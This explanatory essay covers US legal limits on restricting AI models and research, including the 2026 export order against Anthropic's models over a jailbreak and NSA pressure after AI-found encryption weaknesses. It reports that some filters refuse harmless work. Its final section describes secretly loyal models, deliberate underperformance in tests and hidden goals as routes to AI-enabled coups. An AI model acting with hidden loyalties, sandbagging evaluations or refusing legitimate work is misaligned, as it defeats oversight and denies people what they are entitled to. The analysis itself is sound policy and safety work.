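American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication before it happens, violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Courts took from that case the test of whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

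In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin decided that a magazine article met this test. *The Progressive* planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It", by Howard Morland, a journalist who had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article contained born secrets. The judge accepted that stopping publication would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but he thought wrongly allowing it could help cause a nuclear war, which would leave nobody able to exercise any rights. He ordered the magazine not to publish the article.

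That September, while the case was under appeal, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter from another amateur researcher that explained much of the same material. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published its article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the government can ban private citizens from publishing what they have worked out for themselves.

The order kept the article out of print for about six months, although it didn't bind anyone else who could read the same sources. An order against one AI company would have the same weakness, but it could still be worth having if the banks needed only a few months to switch ciphers.

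### Is code speech?

Daniel Bernstein's case against the encryption export rules raised a different question, whether a computer program is speech. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The government told him he needed an arms-export licence. In 1996 a district court held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 and found the licensing rules unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and did not let applicants go to court. It did not decide whether the same protection covers object code, the version that machines run.

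The appeals court later withdrew that ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Like the *Progressive* case, the ruling therefore set no binding precedent. Since then, courts have often allowed restrictions on code because of what it does, for example when it breaks copy protection or helps people make untraceable guns.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write algorithms in a readable language and discuss them with each other, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, since both instruct a machine rather than a person. The comparison is reasonable, though no court has tested it on a large language model. They also expect the First Amendment to protect the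 text people produce with a model, because it is a form of the user's speech and others have a right to receive it.

If Mark and Scher are right, the government has the most freedom to restrict model weights and the least to restrict findings such as the cipher attack, because a mathematical argument that specialists can read is close to the centre of what the First Amendment protects. To block publication of the attack, the government would have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative fears about superintelligent AI would meet it. The government would have a better case against a cipher attack, because it could show a judge evidence of the danger, such as a decrypted bank transfer.

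### Licensing models and classifying research

Mark and Scher examined two laws that Congress might pass. One would require developers to get government approval before releasing a model, and the other would make some AI research secret the way nuclear research is. They consider both policies sound, which makes their finding of legal obstacles more convincing.

Courts would apply the strict test for prior restraints whenever the government tried to enforce the classification of research. Licensing models would be easier to defend, because courts allow licensing of speech if the scheme sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, provides access to a court, and puts the burden on the government to justify a refusal. A licensing rule that singled out particular content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, would also have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.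 Mark and Scher think some safety rules could survive constitutional review. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training in conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

Mark and Scher also argue that no existing agency has the power to run either scheme. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2022 when it ruled that the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push power companies away from coal. In 2024, it also told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. They infer that general powers to set standards or secure defence supplies are not enough, and that Congress must explicitly authorise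 controls on AI models or research.

That is probably right for a permanent licensing system. It is less certain for an order the government presents as a response to a foreign threat, because judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine in that field.

Even with permission from Congress, an agency would be slow to issue rules. Mark and Scher calculate that a significant new rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment and up to another 90 days in a final review. In those seven or eight months, a foreign rival may have caught up. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure, but public comment is one of the few points at which outsiders can influence a rule on secrecy. Congress could keep the comment period for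 the general standard, which doesn't concern any particular secret, and let the agency apply the standard to individual models within days.

### European and British export powers

The European Union has an equivalent of the is-informed letter. Under its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, a national authority can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence, but only on limited grounds, including weapons of mass destruction and military use in a country under an arms embargo. In Britain, the Export Control Act 2002 bars ministers from using export orders to regulate publication or ordinary scientific communication unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it must. An American scientist would have to rely on the Constitution or exemptions in the regulations for similar protection.

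### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States made its largest use of these powers against an AI model on 12 June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a smaller group. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped to test Fable and had approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

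On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (quoted in News Times, 2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Reuters reported that Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, and that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

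Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. It announced the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The shutdown would have been hard to hide, because the product had reached hundreds of millions of people by Anthropic's count. The public might never have heard of the order if it had concerned an unreleased model.

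### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both the government's account and the company's. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account. He said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable, and that officials imposed the control as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

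Anthropic replied that the technique consisted mostly of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic conceded that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a much broader one eventually. It argued that no developer could release any model if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw one.

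The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the Amazon researchers got Fable to produce an exploit in one case, which sounds more serious than fixing flaws. Anthropic later trained a new filter to block the technique. The government may also have had intelligence about who was trying to use the model, but outsiders can't give it credit for evidence they haven't seen.

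In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for such assessments.

### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world is unprecedented.

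Fable's users send it questions over the internet and get answers, but never receive its weights or code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely like this is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology, and that BIS has held that potential access is not enough.

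The government's best reply is that a rival can copy a model through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It's hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should trigger the rule for a model when it doesn't for object code.

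Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal basis plausible. He suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped people build cyberweapons. But Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the models as a whole, without specifying any dangerous answers. That makes the order harder to defend than Rozenshtein expected.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the statute. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so there was little left for a judge to block, but BIS could use the same legal theory again.

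### The Pentagon's blacklist

Many people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, because the two had been in a bitter dispute since the winter. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened either to declare it a supply-chain risk or to treat its models as essential to national security and invoke a law compelling it to supply them. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

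Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models, and argued only that it could not trust the company. In September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by 2 to 1, a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider reliance on Claude a security risk.

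Neither ruling was about the June order, and the evidence that it was another act of retaliation is circumstantial. Hegseth publicly celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But it was the Commerce Department that issued the order, and its officials negotiated with Anthropic almost every day to end it. On 26 June, OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials' concerns went beyond one company. The government had published no standard for restricting a model, so outsiders could not check whether it had treated Anthropic the same way as Anthropic's rivals.

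### The terms of the withdrawal

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. On 30 June, 18 days after the original letter, he withdrew the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

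Fable 5 came back the next day with the new filter. The Decoder found that the filter also rejected harmless programming tasks more often. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations.

The commitments about future models matter more than the 18 days. The June executive order had made cooperation before release voluntary, but Anthropic accepted its new obligations while its best products were switched off. Congress did not vote on those terms. They also apply to only one company, so they lack the main advantage of state action, the ability to bind every firm.

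### How the order fares on the six tests

The order does fairly well on competence, because the government has specialists who test frontier models and agencies that follow foreign intelligence services. But Kessler confirmed that BIS had not sent the order to other departments for review. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but he said that is-informed letters do not need their formal agreement. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

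The harm Lutnick described would have fallen on the public rather than on the officials who made the decision, which counts in the order's favour. But the government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, and no independent body took part in the decision. The case for the order would have been much stronger if an outside evaluator had confirmed the danger.

The order clearly fails the test of a public rule. The statute and regulations are public, but a developer can't learn from them what level of cyber ability, or what kind of jailbreak, will lead to a ban. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what his criteria were, whether the same ability existed in models that remained on sale, and who in the administration could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

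Those questions were an attempt to hold officials accountable, as was the July hearing at which Kessler testified. But the hearing came after the order had ended, and Congress knew to ask only because Anthropic had announced the order. Appeal is an even weaker check, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the decision was unreasonable.

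The order applied "until further notice". It lasted less than three weeks, but its length depended on negotiations with officials who could have kept it in place for years.

### The case for acting fast and in private

The government's defenders can reply that these tests suit decisions that aren't urgent. If officials believe that a foreign intelligence service could use a model to break into American networks that day, they can't wait eight months for a rule. A public explanation of the jailbreak would also teach it to everyone before Anthropic had time to block it. And a temporary restriction that proves too cautious is easier to reverse than a successful attack, since access can be restored, as it was for Fable 5's customers, while stolen files can't be recovered.

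This is a good argument for letting officials suspend a model immediately and keep the jailbreak secret until it stops working. It doesn't justify keeping the legal basis and the general criteria private, because knowing which statute Lutnick used would not have helped an attacker. An emergency also doesn't justify an order with no time limit. Congress could let officials suspend a model for, say, two weeks, and require them to persuade a judge in a closed hearing to extend the suspension.

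BIS has also shown that it can use a published rule. In November 2026 it issued one requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that give companies based in China and certain other countries remote access to significant computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect three days after BIS filed it. Drafting it presumably took much longer, but every company affected can read what it requires.

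In its statement on the June order, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if independent testing found unacceptable risks, and had called for protection against political favouritism. Anthropic has an interest in this, since a fixed process would protect it from a hostile administration and might burden smaller rivals more. But the process it describes would also meet several of the tests that the order failed, and the company had supported the power to block releases before the order was issued.

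Congress had not created such a process when Kessler testified in July. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary system, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. If officials ask a developer to delay a release or keep a finding quiet, it has to consider those tools before it refuses.

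## Who decided what to say about the encryption weaknesses of 2026?

In autumn 2026, after AI models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, the NSA reportedly asked the companies that built the models to stop looking for more. The public learned of the weaknesses on 2 December. By 8 December, neither the companies nor the government had said which encryption methods were affected. Officials and companies have confirmed some of this history, but much of it comes from anonymous sources.

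### Before the public knew

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. They chose not to publish exact dates. VandeHei, who does not name his sources, reports that the private talks began in the summer and also involved Google to a lesser extent. He says the companies told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power.

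The companies apparently had no legal duty to report any of this, but the NSA was already looking for ways to see such work early. It had a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models. In August, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

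The evidence for the pauses in research comes entirely from anonymous sources. Two people told Reuters, in the report carried by Geo News, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work almost stopped in November, and one of the two said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The New York Times had already reported the request to OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei also heard of a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company agreed.

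Security expert Christopher Soghoian writes that the NSA "shut down" the research (Soghoian (2026), *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*), but the Reuters report he cites describes a request. The decision to pause was therefore formally the companies' own, though all three had seen the June export order force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

### Two warnings on one day

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of National Security Systems, which hold classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In its release, partly reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency described the AI discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

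The same day, the NSA issued a much calmer statement with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, but that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

Both statements can be true, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once it can break the encryption. This already endangers military plans that must stay secret until 2050, but it matters little for today's card payments. The owners of classified systems therefore had more reason to hurry than most people. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported the next day that readers who saw both warnings still had trouble reconciling them. The experts it cites saw no evidence that AI had cracked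 modern encryption, though they wanted businesses to adopt the new methods quickly. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, endorsed the move to post-quantum methods that day. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Paoletto (2026) that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed but said it posed no immediate threat.

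The NSA seems to have chosen the date of its warning, which VandeHei reports came sooner than the companies expected. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted closely with the government on "what to disclose and when", which fits his account if they had some influence but did not make the final decision. Their own statement followed three days later. The White House promoted it together with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

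### What the public learned

By 5 December, official statements had established that at least two companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that people were using. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, not in a faulty program, so they had always existed. The statements had also established that the government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, do not share these weaknesses. The public did not learn which methods were weak, how much easier an attack had become, or how or when the models had found the weaknesses.

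The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, added little. Soghoian points out that its statement of 3 December named no methods and seemed to cover only research Anthropic had already published.

That research also caused some confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on certain lattices, mathematical structures related to those behind several post-quantum standards. The attack threatened no system in use. When the government announced its unnamed discoveries two days later, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether officials meant this work. An organisation deciding whether to switch could reasonably wonder if the weakness was in the new standards it was supposed to adopt. On 5 December the companies stated that the attack and the government's discoveries were unrelated. That one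 sentence gave attackers very little information, and officials could have published it with the first warning.

Withholding the names also made the defenders' job harder. A bank may run hundreds of systems that use several encryption methods, and if it knew which methods were weak, it could replace those first. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade like the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and that hurried changes will knock important systems offline. But the advice is to move to post-quantum methods whichever method is weak, so defenders could start without the details.

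### What outsiders did with a shallow secret

Until the end of November, the weaknesses were close to a deep secret, known to company staff and officials. The announcements made them a shallow secret, and outsiders reacted within days. Google and Mozilla sped up their move to new encryption, journalists investigated how the companies and the NSA had handled the findings, and cryptographers tried to guess what the findings were.

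The NSA's guidance listed several encryption methods that operators of classified systems should find and remove. The agency did not say that AI had weakened any of them, and none was approved for those systems anyway. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, nevertheless inferred from the list that the secret might concern elliptic curves, a family of methods that protects much of the web. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him of a break in one particular curve, though cryptographers use "break" more loosely than most people do.

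On 7 December, according to Grubbs, the New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern. No official has confirmed this, and Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. If the guesses are right, the affected family of cryptography stayed secret for less than a week after the first announcement, and only the method of attack and the resources it requires remained hidden.

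The government could have tried to keep the secret deep. President Trump had already ordered federal agencies in June to adopt post-quantum methods because of quantum computers, and officials could have brought the deadlines forward without mentioning AI. This would have given attackers no hint, but it would have misled everyone about the reason, and organisations that expected quantum computers to take decades would have had less cause to hurry. Announcing the discoveries was probably the better choice despite the hint.

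Outsiders still could not check whether the danger justified the secrecy. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Independent experts who knew the facts therefore could not discuss them in public.

Outsiders also could not find out whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses for years. Soghoian considers this the main question, because the agency employs many mathematicians and keeps their work classified. If it had known, it would have left Americans exposed to keep reading other people's messages. There is no public evidence that it knew. The companies' dates would at least show how long the government had known before it warned the public, though they would not settle whether the NSA had known for years.

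### The rules under consideration

On 6 December, Reuters reported, citing the same two anonymous sources, that the NSA was considering three restrictions on AI-powered cryptography and had shared its proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the government meant the proposals as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

One proposal would require people in the AI industry to hold a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. Employees on secret government contracts often need one, but the government has rarely demanded it for theoretical science. AI companies employ many foreign experts, so they would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work if it were classified. It is unclear what law would allow this, since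 the classification rules do not normally cover a company's own findings.

Another proposal would limit what commercial users can do with a model. The limits would apply to academics and security firms as well as criminals, because all of them may ask the same question about a cipher's weaknesses.

The third would give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking result. This could help the public, because the agency can judge a finding and may know whether a foreign service is close to the same result. But if the NSA saw a weakness before the people who could replace the cipher, it could use the weakness to spy in the meantime. The length of time it could keep a finding to itself is not public. A two-week limit would leave it little time to exploit a weakness, but an open-ended right could let it control publication.

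On 8 December, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies (Satter, 2026, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*). But it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The NSA could truthfully deny slowing AI as a whole even if it had asked for a halt in one field. Several outlets have reported the request, though their anonymous sources may overlap, and nobody has denied it directly. It probably happened, but its terms remain uncertain.

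Also on 8 December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed that governments and national laboratories might keep some dangerous AI abilities for themselves, including the ability to break encryption. By then Anthropic had introduced a new policy, quoted by Grubbs, that forbids customers, even those Anthropic has vetted for security work, to use Claude to develop better ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The company expected its safeguards to affect fewer than 6 in every 100,000 sessions on its Opus model, but conceded that they might block legitimate work in number theory and the design of new ciphers. Outsiders can read and criticise this rule, unlike the NSA's proposals, which they know only from press reports.

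### Theft and slow repairs

The case for secrecy starts with the risk of theft. The NSA said in its statement of 8 December that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A rival could learn from the public announcement only that weaknesses existed, but a stolen notebook or model could show where they were, which approaches had failed and what remained to be done.

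This is also the best argument for a pause. A company has to guard a discovery for years, and companies are largely responsible for their own security. If a company pauses its research until it has better security and fewer people with access, a thief has less to steal. The NSA has long kept such work secret, and VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

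Slow repairs make theft more dangerous. Trump's June order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods. Their most important systems must change how they exchange keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the weaknesses and have plenty of engineers, still expect to need until the first half of 2027. A small hospital with old equipment will probably take much longer, and publishing a working attack in the meantime would expose its patients.

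The case for longer secrecy is also stronger for encryption than for ordinary software, because publishing an attack may still harm people after every system has switched ciphers. Installing a repair closes a software flaw in a water pump, but switching to a new cipher does not protect messages that somebody recorded under the old one. If a foreign service copied a hospital's traffic in 2026, a published attack could let it read those records in 2036, even if the hospital switched in 2027.

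These are good reasons to withhold the methods for now. They support the pause less clearly, because it does not stop anyone abroad. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind in cryptography too, and Chinese laboratories kept working, the pause cut the American lead by about two-thirds. The first weeks may have been worth it if the companies used them to improve their security. The longer the pause lasts, the harder it is to justify, because defenders need to know how quickly their ciphers are failing, and the earlier figures on rediscovery suggest that others may find the same weaknesses long before 2035.

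### Who should decide, and what should they restrict?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the decision belongs to the government. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption a special case because the state has a strong interest in it. He said "who sees what when" is a decision that "the government correctly has decided they get to make". Elected leaders have a better claim than a company to choose between the safety of different groups. But Altman describes a power that the government decided it had, rather than one a legislature gave it. His company also benefits from deferring, because the government then shares the blame if something goes wrong.

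Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, separates two decisions that Altman treats together. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, especially when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it, so a ban on trying would leave everyone relying on ciphers that nobody had tested with the best tools. Goldwasser also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the field. Her distinction still holds, because the risk of theft is a reason to restrict who can see the work but does not by itself show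 that the work should stop.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their statement of 5 December. They defended testing models for cryptographic abilities as good practice and did not mention a pause. If the reported pauses are real, the companies were publicly defending research they had stopped at the government's request.

Soghoian points out that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics, so a government cannot control this knowledge permanently, but it may be satisfied with a delay if that gives hospitals and banks time to switch. He also wants officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. If people do not believe the agency that issues the warning, some will ignore it and others will suspect a trick. His proposals would address this distrust, which more secrecy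 makes worse.

Castro, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave Americans more exposed. He bases this partly on the earlier disputes over the Clipper chip and the weakened random-number standard. He also points out that Britain, Australia and Canada have passed or are considering laws that help the authorities access encrypted communications. A government that wants weak encryption for its investigators is a poor judge of how much research into weak encryption the public needs. The precedents are a reason not to rely on the NSA's word alone, but they don't show that it is acting in bad faith now, and its public warning will make its own spying harder if other countries follow the advice.

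Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, is most worried about independent research. He says commercial models have already refused to help colleagues with ordinary academic work that the models would have helped with weeks earlier. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while small firms and universities go without. Some researchers would then move abroad, and others would join AI companies, where their work would be secret even without formal classification. The refusals would also hinder engineers who need to understand the new weaknesses and design replacements for the affected encryption.

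His forecast of a catastrophe may be too gloomy, since academics can still work with pen and paper or with models whose weights are public. But those models are months behind the best ones, and the disputed findings came from models that nobody outside the companies could use. The NSA's review in the 1980s was voluntary, so researchers could ignore it and publish anyway. Today a company can enforce a restriction by changing what its model will answer, without a law, a court order or the researcher's consent. The effect on a university cryptographer is the same whether Anthropic tightened its rules on its own judgment or under pressure from the NSA.

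### Who held the four powers

The table shows who held each of the four powers over the findings, and how the reported proposals would change this.

| Power | Autumn 2026 | Under the NSA's reported proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Each company, for its own findings and users | The NSA |
| Applying it | The companies, in consultation with the government | The NSA would see findings first; who would decide on publication is unclear |
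| Reviewing the decision | Nobody outside the companies and the executive, as far as is publicly known | No independent reviewer reported |
| Ending the secrecy | The companies, the government, or anyone who found the weaknesses independently | Unclear |

The companies had more power than the government at first, when only they knew what their models had found. They could have published without warning anyone, and American law gave officials no obvious way to stop them. After the companies reported the findings, the government gained influence over the research and apparently chose when the public would hear about it. NIST could change its encryption standards but had no evident control over whether the findings stayed secret. Outsiders cannot tell which side would have won if a company had insisted on publishing, because no such dispute has become public.

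The process most clearly lacked independent review. The companies and the NSA could challenge each other's judgment in private, and their interests differ. A company may want to reassure its customers when the agency wants silence. But nobody in those talks owed their main duty to the bank's customers or the hospital's patients, and as far as outsiders can tell, no court or congressional committee reviewed the decision.

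Anthropic and OpenAI also gave no date or condition for publishing their methods, and there is no public sign that officials have set one. The end of the migration would be an obvious time to reconsider, but someone would still have to decide how much protection the old recorded messages deserve. Until then, another laboratory could find the same weaknesses and publish them without asking the companies or the NSA.

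## How could control over secrets serve authoritarian rule?

No public evidence suggests that the companies or the NSA used the encryption weaknesses of 2026 against anyone. But for months, apparently without independent oversight, a few people knew about weaknesses in systems that everyone else trusted. Such a position would be useful to any leader of a government or company who wanted to escape the control of voters and judges.

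Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, give the most detailed account of how this could happen. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, who can refuse to fire, and officials, who can stall or talk to the press. If AI could do these people's work, a leader would no longer need their consent. They think the leader might then take power by force, or remove the checks on an elected office one at a time, a process political scientists call backsliding.

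### Exclusive access and concealed abilities

A developer's staff normally use a new model before anyone else. Anthropic's staff, for example, worked with Mythos Preview for weeks before the company announced it. The delay usually has a harmless reason, such as testing.

Davidson and colleagues expect fewer people to have early access as models become more dangerous, because companies will keep the strongest abilities from most of their own employees. A chief executive could still demand unmonitored access by arguing that it saves time or reduces legal risk, and a president could demand it for national security. Once models can do AI research themselves, the company may no longer need the researchers who now see its best work.

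*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, examines what happens when a company uses a model only internally. The company could use each model to help build a better one while customers continued to buy an older product. Outsiders might not notice, because they mostly judge progress by what companies release. The report warns that a small group could gain enough power this way to threaten a government, though it acknowledges that parts of this scenario are speculative.

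Concealing an AI ability keeps other people from preparing for it. A rival won't build a defence against it, a legislature won't regulate it, and a judge can't order a company to stop using a model the court hasn't been told about. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, no law required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do. A 2026 paper, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, still describes outside oversight of these models as limited.

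### Loyalties hidden in a model

A developer could also train a model to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. Davidson and colleagues call this a secret loyalty and describe how it might spread:

1. A chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that obey only him.
2. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him.
3. Those models help to design their successors and pass the loyalty on.
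4. The army buys systems built with these models, tests them, finds nothing wrong and deploys them.
5. The systems obey the army until the executive tells them to do something else.

Such a model could also do badly on purpose when outsiders tested it, so they would underestimate what its owner could do.

Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until they could act on it. But Davidson and colleagues concede that the deception was basic and easy to discover, and that hiding a loyalty in a major model would take so much technical work that coworkers would probably notice. They also cite an experiment in which several teams searched a model for a goal that researchers had hidden in it. The teams that could inspect the training data found the goal, while a team that could only question the model did not. A company that keeps its training data from auditors therefore makes it easier to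 hide a loyalty in its models, even if it only wants to protect trade secrets.

An AI's loyalty can be dangerous even if it isn't secret. Suppose an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never specifies which comes first. If the specification is classified, the public may learn which the robots will obey only when the head of state gives an illegal order.

### Unpublished rules and hidden mistakes

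Governments rarely have the staff to enforce every law. Davidson and colleagues point out that cheap AI labour would remove this limit and let a leader pursue opponents for offences that everyone commits.

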